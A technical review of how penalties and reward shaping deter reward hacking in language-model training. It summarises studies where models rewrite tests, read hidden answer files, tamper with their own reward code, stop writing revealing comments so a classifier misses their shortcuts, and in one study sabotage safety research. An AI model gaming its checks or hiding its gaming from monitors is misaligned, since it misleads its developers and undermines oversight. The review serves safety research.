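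Later work supports the choice of chi-squared but disputes how much the method guarantees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²), can keep the reward under control in heavy-tailed cases where KL fails. In their experiments, stricter penalties from this family kept the training reward closer to a more reliable reward. They made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially or attacked them with chosen tokens, so the experiments show that the remedy works but not that the problem is common.

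Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still reached situations the original policy never did, where the guarantee doesn't apply. This happened because the separate network that estimates the divergence had been trained too little. Training it longer made such visits much rarer. Liu and colleagues also propose maximising the lowest true reward possible given how the proxy correlates with it. This improved worst-case results and kept the true reward competitive with the older method's.

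### Capping the payoff

The second remedy changes the reward itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two principles: the reward should have an upper limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and r_ref its score for a reference answer from the model before reinforcement learning. An answer as good as the reference earns 0.5, and no answer can earn more than 1. If gaming raises the score from 4 points above the reference to 8, it gains 4 points of ordinary reward but only 0.018 under PAR. For gaming that a monitor does catch, such a cap also makes a fixed penalty sufficient.

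Fu and colleagues tested the first principle by training Gemma2-2B with PPO while varying the KL coefficient and a hard ceiling on the reward. They measured quality by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answer to the reference. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate, and lowering the ceiling had a similar effect. To test the second principle, they tried a curve that started almost flat and then rose abruptly. The model learned slowly at first and gamed the reward later.

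In the main comparison, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, plain PPO ended with a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1%, and PAR with 70.8%. Rescaling rewards between the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, probably because the cap rose along with the rewards. A cap therefore has to stay fixed relative to the rewards that honest answers receive.

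PAR also strengthens the KL penalty indirectly. Its curve has a slope of one quarter near the reference score, so a given KL coefficient restrains the model about four times as strongly there as it would with the ordinary reward. The benchmark comparison didn't include plain PPO with a larger KL coefficient, so it can't separate this effect from the cap's.

The cap also does not make gaming unattractive in the long run. An answer can gain at most 0.5 over the reference, but with the KL coefficient of 0.005 used in the main experiments, that gain would multiply its odds by e¹⁰⁰ at the optimum. PAR seems instead to slow the approach to that optimum. Fu and colleagues say its main benefit is a longer period in which a developer can stop training with a good model, and that it does little to improve the best model from each run.

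Honest improvements also earn very little near the cap. How much this hinders useful learning depends on whether high scores still reflect quality. It may have mattered little in these experiments, because the reward model's scores stopped tracking judged quality once PAR's reward passed about 0.8. It would matter in an example from Kwa and colleagues, where capped rewards give a stock-trading system no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) offers independent theoretical support for bounded rewards. In its model, the best reward is a simple threshold, which a curve like PAR's approximates smoothly.

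The benefit was smaller with GRPO. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the ordinary reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as training continued, while PAR ended near 0.62. For Qwen3-4B, the ordinary reward did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues think PAR mainly helps PPO and similar methods, by stabilising their learned estimate of the average reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also undo the way PAR levels off high rewards. If half a group scores 4 above the reference and half scores 8, the advantages are −1 and +1 with or without PAR, whereas a hard ceiling at 4 would make them all zero.

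Neither experiment used a task like the coding task, where the reward for gaming is already capped and a real solution earns the same amount. Lowering that cap would reduce the reward for real solutions as much as the reward for tampering, and undetected tampering would still earn more than the average honest attempt.

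## Does deterrence at one decision carry over to the next in the same task?

A penalty that deters tampering early in a task can be too small later, because the gain from tampering can grow. A coding agent that works for hundreds of steps may have many chances to tamper. Early on, weakening a test may gain it little because an honest fix is still likely to work. Near the end, if the tests are still failing, tampering may be the only way left to pass.

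If the training program penalises each act of gaming separately, the break-even condition for a single decision applies again in every situation s that the agent can reach:

P > Δ(s) / (q(s) − f(s)).

Here Δ(s) is the net gain from gaming in that situation, including any later reward it makes possible, and q(s) and f(s) are the monitor's detection and false-positive rates there. A fixed penalty has to satisfy all these conditions, so the situation with the highest ratio determines its size. The table shows three invented examples in which honest work earns nothing and the monitor raises no false alarms.

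| Chance to game | Payoff | Detection rate | Fixed penalty needed | Multiple of payoff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening one test early on | 0.5 | 80% | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Hiding a special case in a helper file | 1.0 | 20% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Replacing all the tests at the end | 3.0 | 80% | 3.75 | 1.25 |

The hidden special case is the hardest to deter, although its payoff is only a third of that from replacing all the tests. A penalty based on the average payoff of 1.5 and the average detection rate of 60% would be 2.5, which would deter only the early tampering. Scaling the penalty with the payoff doesn't solve this, because the lowest detection rate still determines the multiple.

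### One flat penalty for the whole task

The calculation changes if a single penalty covers the whole episode. Suppose an agent has two chances to game, each worth a reward of 1, and honest work earns nothing. At the end, a monitor always detects any gaming, and the training program subtracts 1.5 however often the agent gamed. Gaming once earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but gaming twice earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. After the agent has gamed once, it will lose the 1.5 whatever it does next, so gaming again adds 1 to its reward with no further penalty.

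| Penalty | Gaming once | Gaming twice | Gain from gaming again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Flat 1.5 per episode | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Flat 2.5 per episode | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 1.5 for each act | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 times the total gained | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

A flat penalty of 2.5 makes honesty the best plan for the whole episode, but once the agent has gamed, doing so again adds no further penalty. The flat penalty must also exceed everything the agent could gain by gaming at every chance, so 200 chances worth 1 each would require more than 200. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for each act works for any number of chances, so a penalty that grows with repetition isn't needed here.

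The last two designs give the same results only because both chances pay the same. If the later chance were worth 10, taking it would still gain the agent 8.5 under a charge of 1.5 per act, but would lose it 5 under a penalty of 1.5 times the total gained. A fixed charge of more than 10 per act would also deter it. In many tasks the agent receives its whole reward at the end, so the developer can see the total but not how much each act contributed. In those tasks, a penalty scaled to the total is easier to apply than one scaled to the gain from each act.

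With the flat penalty of 1.5, deterrence can also break down during training. Let r be the probability that the model games again after gaming once. Gaming at the first chance then earns r − 0.5 on average. Whenever the model games at that chance, training increases r, because gaming again gains 1. Once r exceeds 0.5, gaming at the first chance also yields a net gain on average. This may take a long time if the model seldom games at the first chance, since r increases only in episodes where it does.

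### Marginal deterrence

When detection is certain, a flat penalty per episode provides no marginal deterrence, the subject of Polinsky and Shavell's kidnapping example. The idea is older than Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), but economists widely associate it with that paper. Stigler wrote that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He offered marginal deterrence as an alternative to Becker's explanation of why punishments shouldn't all be as severe as possible.

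Stigler's rule is that the expected penalty should rise at least as fast as the expected gain, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net gain. A flat penalty breaks this rule, while a payoff-scaled penalty satisfies it for gaming of any size if the multiple is at least 1/q. Even where a large fixed penalty would make all gaming unprofitable, a language model will still game occasionally, so scaling is still useful to keep larger gaming from bringing a larger net gain.

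Imperfect detection gives a flat penalty some marginal effect. Stigler notes that if each offence has a probability p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the monitor catches each act half the time, gaming a second time raises the chance of a penalty from 50% to 75%, so a flat penalty must exceed 4 to outweigh a further gain of 1. If the monitor catches 90% of acts, gaming a second time raises the chance only from 90% to 99%, and the penalty must exceed 11.1. A better monitor therefore makes a flat penalty more effective at preventing the first act, but once the detection rate is above 50%, it makes the penalty less effective at preventing the second.

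When the total penalty is limited, marginal deterrence can require leaving a single act of gaming profitable. Suppose a reward clip limits the total penalty to 1.5 in the two-chance example. Gaming twice then earns at least 0.5 under any schedule. If the developer sets the penalty at 0.4 for gaming once and 1.5 for gaming twice, the agent earns 0.6 from gaming once and 0.5 from gaming twice, so it does best by gaming once.

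Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, analyse this trade-off for an authority that can investigate only a fixed number of people. When many people offend, each is less likely to be investigated, so the same penalties can produce either a low-crime outcome or a crime wave. They found that in a crime wave, it always helps to reduce the penalty for moderate crimes by some amount, but that otherwise the maximum penalty for every crime is often best. Something similar could happen in training if a developer could afford to send only the 50 most suspicious of 512 answers to an expensive judge. The judge could see all the gamed answers if there were 25, but at most 20% of them if there were 250.

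In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) conclude that when an authority monitors all levels of an activity equally, it should legalise some very minor acts. They reach this conclusion by weighing the harm from each act against the cost of enforcement. Their reasoning would apply to a developer who could tolerate small shortcuts, but not to one who wanted to eliminate gaming.

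### Checking one decision at a time

An agent with 20 chances to game can choose which ones to take in about a million ways, so a developer can't easily check that a penalty makes every combination unprofitable. The one-shot deviation principle from game theory lets the developer check one decision at a time. Under this principle, a plan is optimal in every situation if the agent can never gain by departing from it at one decision and then following it again. This holds for any task with a limited number of steps, and for endless tasks if rewards are bounded and the agent discounts later ones.

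The principle requires checking even situations that the plan itself would never lead to. Suppose the plan is never to game, and the flat penalty is 1.5. Gaming only at the first chance loses 0.5, and so does gaming only at the second, but gaming again after a first act gains 1. A developer who left out this third case would wrongly conclude that the penalty works. With a penalty of 1.5 per act, all three departures lose 0.5.

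Honesty can be the best plan overall even when a check fails. Under the flat penalty of 2.5, the check after an act of gaming fails too, yet an agent at the start of the task does best by never gaming. The failure means only that once the agent has gamed, nothing discourages it from gaming again.

The principle assumes that the agent can behave differently in different situations. A model might instead have no record of its earlier gaming, perhaps because the early steps no longer fit in its context. Suppose it games with the same probability p at each chance. Under the flat penalty of 1.5, its average reward is

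1.5p² − p.

Expected reward falls until p reaches one third and then rises. Training would therefore push a model that starts below one third towards honesty, and one that starts above it towards gaming every time. Small departures from honesty lose reward, but gaming at every chance earns 0.5.

### Conditions from repeated games

Recent work on repeated games gives general conditions for deterring people or organisations that face the same enforcer many times. The two conditions below are not about model training, but they help show what a penalty has to cover.

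Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks that pay independent providers for services such as data storage or wireless coverage. Each provider passes or fails an audit in every period. One that fails loses part of a deposit and drops to a lower reputation tier, which pays less. Qazi defines the deterrence ratio as

Γ = max (Δ / ε),

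where Δ is the gain from a violation, ε is the amount by which it raises the chance of failing the audit, and the maximum covers every profitable violation in every state of the network. In the table of three chances to game, Γ would be 5.

Qazi proves that honest service is always worthwhile if and only if the lost deposit plus the discounted loss from a lower reputation is at least Γ in every tier. In one example, Γ is 20 but the deposit can't exceed 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the pay gap between good standing and probation has to be about 10.5 to make up the difference.

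A training program could create a similar future loss by ending the episode when the monitor flags an act. If each honest step earns 0.1, an agent stopped at step 20 of a 200-step task loses 18 in future reward, but one stopped at step 190 loses only 1. The threat is therefore weakest near the end of the task. Qazi's model has the same weakness at the lowest reputation tier, where providers have the least left to lose.

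The proof assumes that no action both costs more than honest service and is less likely to fail an audit. Without this assumption, heavy penalties could make excessive caution attractive, so, as Qazi notes, they would also need an upper limit. Penalties in the coding task need an upper limit too, because heavy ones could make it attractive to submit the trivial program, which the monitor never flags.

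Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Byzantine*, consider a company department that reports honestly until it has built up trust, then makes one very large false claim. Their condition for preventing this is

immediate penalty + δ/(1 − δ) × later loss per period ≥ one-time gain,

where δ is the discount factor. With an immediate penalty of 5, a later loss of 1 per period and δ = 0.9, the left side is 14. The department would turn down every smaller gain and then accept one of 20, and its long honest record would give no warning.

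In a training episode with a fixed end, the later loss shrinks at every step and reaches zero at the last one, where the immediate penalty alone has to outweigh the gain. As with a single decision, a fixed penalty must therefore exceed the largest possible gain, while a payoff-scaled penalty grows with the gain. Neither penalty acts directly on a large gain that never comes up in training.

### How one penalty reaches many steps

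Most training on multi-step tasks gives a single reward for the whole episode, which *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes as treating the entire episode as one decision. GRPO usually applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote. If an agent is penalized for tampering at one step out of ten, the update also makes its nine honest steps less likely. These errors tend to cancel out over many episodes if the same honest steps appear in episodes without gaming, but this takes more data when episodes are longer.

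The two-chance example shows how much the timing of the penalty matters. The table uses four episodes, one for each combination of honest and gamed decisions, and gives the advantage for the second decision without dividing by the standard deviation. In the last two columns, the advantage counts only rewards and penalties from that decision onwards.

| Decisions in the episode | Flat 1.5, whole episode counted | Flat 1.5 at the end, later rewards only | 1.5 charged at each act, later rewards only |
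|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, honest | +0.125 | +0.625 | +0.250 |
| Gamed, honest | −0.375 | −0.875 | +0.250 |
| Honest, gamed | −0.375 | +0.125 | −0.250 |
| Gamed, gamed | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.250 |

When training credits each decision with the whole episode's reward, it most strongly reinforces gaming at both decisions. Crediting each decision only with rewards from that point on doesn't fix this if the penalty still arrives at the end. If an agent games first and then acts honestly, its honest decision gets the lowest advantage, because the penalty is still to come and the decision earns nothing to offset it. If the program penalizes each act of gaming as it happens, honest decisions have a positive advantage and gamed ones a negative advantage, whatever the agent did before.

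Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips over several turns, with a reward at each turn. A correct program earns 1 plus its speed-up over a reference program, with the speed-up capped at 3. The advantage at each turn counts only the rewards from that turn onwards. A program that never runs the required type of code counts as incorrect and earns nothing at that turn, which amounts to forfeiture at each step. The payoff from gaming varies, because a fake threefold speed-up would earn 4, while a program that only matched the reference speed would earn 2. But the main comparison is between training with and without the check for the required code, so it doesn't test forfeiture against a fixed penalty.

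Rewarding only the whole episode can also hide a decline in individual steps. In one programming experiment from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the episode reward rose by 0.331 during training while the average score for individual steps fell by 0.097. Gaming at single steps could go unnoticed in the same way, though this decline wasn't necessarily gaming.

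Step-level penalties require a monitor with very few false alarms. In a 200-step task, a false-positive rate of 1% per step produces an average of two false alarms per honest episode. At 2.44 each, these penalties would subtract about 4.9, roughly three times the honest reward of 1.55 in the coding task. An agent could avoid most of that loss by stopping early. A single flat penalty per episode would limit the loss to 2.44, but about 87% of honest episodes would incur it if the errors were independent.

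### When gaming starts and whether it continues

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies 17 models on research tasks. In the 51 runs where the start of gaming could be located, which came from nine of the models, gaming began at a median of 71% of the way through. If training episodes follow the same pattern, the threat of ending an episode would be weak at the point where gaming usually starts. A monitor that checked only the early steps would also miss most of the gaming.

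Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, looked at what models do after they first game a task. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in context, and ran each model 20 times. A simulated file system contained a hidden file with the answer, and reading it counted as gaming. The models often played several games before they first read the file, but after that they almost always gamed again.

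Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive, but there are simpler explanations. A model that has found the file can use it again with little effort. Some runs may also have been more prone to gaming from the start. If half the runs always gamed and half never did, the overall gaming rate would be 50%, but the rate among runs that had already gamed would be 100%.

The pattern still affects how large a penalty needs to be. An agent that finds the file in the third game can use it again in the next seven, so its gain from looking may be eight wins instead of one. A penalty on each use would remove those later gains, but a small penalty for the whole run would not. Roth and colleagues didn't train or penalise the models, so their results don't show whether a penalty would stop the pattern.

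No multi-turn training experiment seems to have measured how often a model games at each step after training with a penalty. The closest experiments apply the penalty to a whole episode. In the longer conversations from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score of those replies. Each type of flaw lowered that reward by 0.5 only once, no matter how many replies contained it.

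This is a flat penalty for each type of flaw, and it has the same weakness as the two-chance example. Suppose a flaw raises the score of any reply that contains it by 1. Using it in one of four replies raises the average by 0.25, which is less than the penalty of 0.5. Using it in all four raises the average by 1, twice the penalty. The method still worked overall, since quality stayed high with the penalties and declined without them. But the published results don't show whether the remaining flaws were concentrated in conversations that already contained one.

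In *hacktrace*, too, each episode received only one penalty, however many of its three turns the model used. The monitor read only the final turn and the labels described only the final files, so both could miss a shortcut that the model tried early and later replaced with honest code. The large fall in gaming under the heaviest penalties was therefore measured only in finished programs, and it doesn't show whether the model also tried fewer shortcuts along the way.

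## Does deterrence last through further training and after the penalty ends?

A developer may want to drop a penalty once gaming is rare, because monitors cost money to run and their false alarms penalise honest work. If training stops at the same time, the weights no longer change, so the model keeps its habits. If training continues, gaming can again earn the model more reward, and the model may return to it. Deterrence can also weaken while the penalty is in force, because the model, its tasks and the monitor's accuracy all change.

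### Why the pressure fades

A penalty reduces gaming only when the model games the reward and the monitor detects it. In the coding task, Wong and colleagues sampled 256 answers at each training step. At a tampering rate of 10%, about 26 of those answers involve tampering. At 0.01%, a tampered answer appears about once every 39 steps, and the penalty does nothing to discourage tampering in the steps between.

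The logistic curve from the first section shows how much this slows the decline. With the 90% monitor and a penalty of 3.0, tampering earns 0.45 less than an honest attempt. Training then changes the tampering rate p at a speed proportional to

(net gain after penalties) × p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the slope of the average reward, and the other comes from the curve that turns z into a probability. When p is small, each halving of p takes about twice as long as the one before. The table gives times in arbitrary units because the real times depend on the learning rate.

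| Tampering rate when the penalty ends | Time to fall to that rate from 50% | Time to return to 50% without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 7 |
| 1% | 240 | 55 |
| 0.1% | 2,251 | 519 |

Rare tampering also returns slowly, because it seldom collects the reward that would reinforce it. But it returns in 23% of the time that suppressing it took, because tampering gains 1.95 without the penalty and lost only 0.45 with it. A larger payoff would speed its return. If tampering earned 7 instead of 3.5, it would climb from 0.1% to 50% in about 186 units of time instead of 519. GRPO and updates from other problems also change these speeds.

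In theory, training with a KL term eventually erases the effect of an old penalty, because the best policy doesn't depend on earlier rewards. A developer could preserve some of the effect by replacing the original model in the KL term with the penalised one. If the penalty had cut the odds of gaming a hundredfold, the final odds would also be a hundred times lower than if the original model had been kept.

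The penalty's benefit lasts longer if the model learns to do the task while the penalty is on. Suppose the solve rate rises from 35% to 70% in that time. The net gain from tampering then falls from 1.95 to 0.90, and once the penalty ends, tampering takes about 120 units instead of 55 to return from 1% to 50%.

A penalty that once deterred gaming can also fail if the problems get harder or the monitor gets weaker. With a 10% false-positive rate and a 35% solve rate, a penalty of 3.0 stops deterring gaming once the detection rate falls below 75%.

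### When a small tendency grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses training with a checker that accepts every correct answer and some gamed ones, and rewards both equally. A developer who removes a penalty leaves the model in this position. Let s be the gamed share of accepted answers. The paper proves that s grows when

L + sB > 0.

B measures how much the weight changes that favour gamed answers differ from those that favour correct ones, and is never negative. The term sB is small when gaming is rare, because rare answers contribute little to the update. L, which the paper calls leakage, measures whether learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours gamed answers over correct ones. If L is positive, the gamed share grows however small it is at the start. If L is negative, it grows only when s is above −L/B. B and L both change during training, so a share that is shrinking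 now may grow later.

In the paper's simplest example, the model has one adjustable number for each of three kinds of answer: correct, gamed and rejected. If their probabilities are p_G, p_H and p_N, the logarithm of p_H/p_G changes at the rate

p_N × (p_H − p_G).

Gaming then grows only where it is already more common than correct answers. If the coding model solves a problem 35% of the time and tampers 1% of the time, the rate is −0.22, so tampering declines relative to real solutions. If it solves the problem only 0.5% of the time and still tampers 1% of the time, the rate is +0.005, and tampering slowly takes over. A low average frequency of gaming can therefore hide growth on the hardest problems.

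The paper's experiments started with much more gaming than a successful penalty would leave. In a simulation where 10% of accepted answers were initially gamed, correctness rose throughout the recorded period. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 30% of the demonstrations used to prepare the model were correct and 30% were gamed. After 20 rounds of GRPO training, 99.4% of its answers passed the check but only 2.2% were correct.

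The paper also describes a correction that uses reliable labels from audits to push the model away from gamed answers. Under certain assumptions, this keeps the gamed share below a limit that falls exponentially towards a floor, which is above zero if training keeps favouring gaming. One assumption is that the correction's strength falls no faster than the gamed share. In the example with three adjustable numbers, the strength falls with the square of the share, so the assumption fails as gaming becomes rare.

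Khalifa and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a small tendency can grow. After fine-tuning on data in which 1.2% of the solutions were gamed, their models almost never gamed the arithmetic puzzle. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning without a penalty, several learned to game it, though Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When they removed the gamed solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gaming stayed near zero throughout the run.

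They also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. In all three models, gaming took longest to rise sharply when 5% of the solutions were gamed. In Llama-3.2-3B, gaming eventually reached about 80% with all three shares, so a weaker initial tendency only delayed it. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at 45% to 52% with the other two. Fine-tuning created these tendencies, and a tendency that remains after a penalty might behave differently.

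### Longer training with the penalty on

The *hacktrace* experiments continued some runs from 120 steps to 240 or 360, with the penalty in place throughout. The next table shows what share of passing programs on the separate test problems were gamed, for runs trained on the mix that included problems with wrong tests. Five to eight of the original 16 runs in each group were continued.

| Penalty weight and probe | Steps 20–120 | Steps 140–240 | Steps 260–360 |
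|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, generation probe | 81.3% | 94.8% | – |
| 0.5, self-report probe | 52.5% | 40.9% | – |
| 1, generation probe | 29.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1, self-report probe | 38.8% | 37.5% | 50.9% |
| 10, generation probe | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 10, self-report probe | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.0% |

At a weight of 1, the two probes gave similar results at first and very different ones later. This fits the earlier break-even estimates for problems with correct tests, in which a weight of 1 was enough for the generation probe but not for the self-report probe. It can take hundreds of steps to tell whether a penalty close to break-even works, so a developer who stopped at step 120 would have learned little.

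The size of the difference is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 50.9% figure runs from 17.5% to 83.8%. At a weight of 0.5, gaming persisted with both probes, and the generation probe still did worse.

Gaming can also return under a penalty that was large enough at first. In another *hacktrace* experiment, the monitor was a simple classifier based on the words in the program, with a weight of 10. Gamed programs made up 5.6% of passing training programs between steps 21 and 120, and 46% between steps 121 and 240. By then, the model had mostly stopped writing the comments that revealed its shortcuts. Of the 344 gamed programs in the later period, the classifier scored 339 below 0.5, while the generation probe, which wasn't used in this training, flagged 96%. Most of the gaming came from a few runs, so the average doesn't describe a typical run.

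### After the penalty ends

No published experiment seems to have trained a model with a penalty for gaming, removed the penalty, and continued training while gaming still increased reward. The theory above predicts that gaming will return if the model still gains from it, but nobody appears to have measured how long that takes.

The closest case is the padding penalty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, which the program dropped and later reintroduced. The most common flaws in the counselling task persisted at low rates until the end of training, so their penalties stayed on the list. If those penalties had ended, the flaws would have had a starting point from which to increase.

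In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) saw gaming fall and then return, although nothing penalized it. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems with the same rewards as the coding task and let them rewrite the tests. For about ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests contained checks that their own programs failed. They then turned to honest solutions. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. All five runs of each model followed this pattern.

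Whether and how soon the models returned to tampering depended on how much reward they earned honestly. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to tampering, though Llama-3.2-3B did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner tampering returned. A drop in gaming may therefore last only until the model finds a version that earns reward. However, these models had learned that one method failed, and a penalty might leave a different or stronger habit than that.

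Models face no penalty after training, so testing them with fixed weights shows how far deterrence lasts. Wu and Tang trained some models with penalties based on their internal activations, then let them rewrite the tests again. Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its answers after training without a penalty, 64.8% after a penalty that subtracted an amount unrelated to the reward, and 24.9% after one that subtracted a share of the reward.

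This isn't clear evidence for scaling a penalty with the payoff, because the two penalties also differed in size and the payoff didn't vary. Every successful tampered answer earned 3.5 before the penalty. If half of a group tampers and those answers score one standard deviation above average on the activation measure, the first penalty subtracts 2.0 from a successful tampered answer and the second subtracts about 5.1.

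### New tasks

A penalty can also reduce gaming on tasks where the developer never applied it. After penalising models on the arithmetic puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues tested them on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. A language model judged which of the programs that passed the visible tests were gamed. As the penalty rose from zero to 0.75, the gamed share of these passing programs fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

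On the puzzle, the model had learned to override the test, while on HumanEval it wrote programs that returned the expected outputs for the visible examples. The penalty therefore reduced a kind of gaming it had never covered. But 15% is still five times the 3% that Khalifa and colleagues measured in the model before any training on the puzzle.

The penalties were in place throughout reinforcement learning, so they may have prevented the model from learning to game, rather than changed a habit it already had. The judge was also imperfect. Its chance-corrected agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models and problem sets, where 1 is perfect agreement.

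In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward. A small share of the time, the models then rewrote their own reward code, which they hadn't been trained to do. Retraining them not to game the early tasks reduced this tampering but didn't eliminate it. The models were much less capable than current ones, and the result doesn't show how a penalty during the original training would have worked.

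### Wider misbehaviour

Gaming can also affect behaviour outside the training tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) found that models which learned to game coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Preventing the gaming also prevented this wider misalignment.

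Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, using prompts that described the available loopholes. Misalignment rose with gaming in the runs that learned to game, but did not rise in the runs that never learned to. Closing the loopholes in a control version of the task also kept misalignment low.

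Penalising the use of a loophole differs from closing it, though, because the reward still reinforces any gaming that the monitor misses. These results suggest that a penalty that keeps the model from learning to game would also prevent the wider misalignment, but they don't show how much gaming a monitor can miss before that misalignment appears.

How a model behaves elsewhere depends on more than how much it games. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that gaming was acceptable, it gamed the tasks but was about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned to game. They cite another replication that found no benefit from this method. They also tried first fine-tuning a model on 56,000 artificial documents that described gaming as harmless. That model spoke more favourably of gaming, even when challenged, but after learning to game it was more misaligned than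 models without this preparation. A developer therefore can't rely on what a model says about gaming to predict how it will behave after further training.

Further training can make a model behave well in ordinary conversations but leave its misbehaviour intact in settings that the training doesn't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on programs with hidden security flaws, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The models could then pass standard tests but still give harmful answers when the prompt resembled the earlier programming data, for example by asking for the reply as a Python string. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning with no penalty.

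### Telling the outcomes apart

When a monitor flags less and less gaming, the model may have stopped gaming, stopped only where the penalty applied, or begun to game in ways the monitor misses. To tell which, the developer needs reliable labels that don't depend on the monitor, for tasks with and without the penalty.

| | Flagged by the monitor | Actual gaming, training tasks | Actual gaming, similar tasks without a penalty |
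|---|---|---|---|
| The model has stopped gaming | Little | Little | Little |
| It has stopped only where penalised | Little | Little | Much |
| The monitor no longer detects the gaming | Little | Much | Usually much |

More data from the same imperfect checker can't replace true labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that without further information about correctness, the full training record of every prompt, answer, reward and update looks the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or include gamed ones. In the coding task, Wong and colleagues had true labels to compare their monitors with. Representation drift can also give an early warning.

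Test tasks should closely resemble the training tasks in order to reveal gaming that has stopped only where the developer penalised it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure programs and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure programs, the model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, so it would have looked safe if tested only on those questions. The figure was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template.

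A test of deterrence must also leave the loophole open. Testing with it closed is useful for measuring whether the model can do the task honestly. Wu and Tang did both. After the penalty that took a share of the reward, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of test problems when it couldn't rewrite the tests, compared with 15.2% for a model that had never had the chance to tamper. Its honest ability had largely recovered, but it still tampered in about a quarter of its answers when it could.

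Gaming also falls if the model stops answering. In the *hacktrace* runs that used only problems with correct tests, a self-report penalty of weight 10 kept gaming close to zero through step 360. But the average share of empty programs rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2%. With the generation probe, honest passes fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%. Refitting the self-report probe on more complete labels largely prevented the collapse, so the monitor was more responsible for it than the size of the penalty was. Reporting honest passes per attempt, as *hacktrace* does, reveals the problem.

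Even with perfect labels, a small sample can't show that gaming has disappeared. If a developer checks n independent answers and finds no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *hacktrace* reports a rate of 0.0% for the generation probe at a weight of 1, based on roughly 460 passing programs. The true rate could therefore be about 0.7%, or higher because programs from the same run tend to be alike. In the simple model at the start of this section, tampering at 0.7% would take about 15% as long to return to 50% as tampering at 0.1%.
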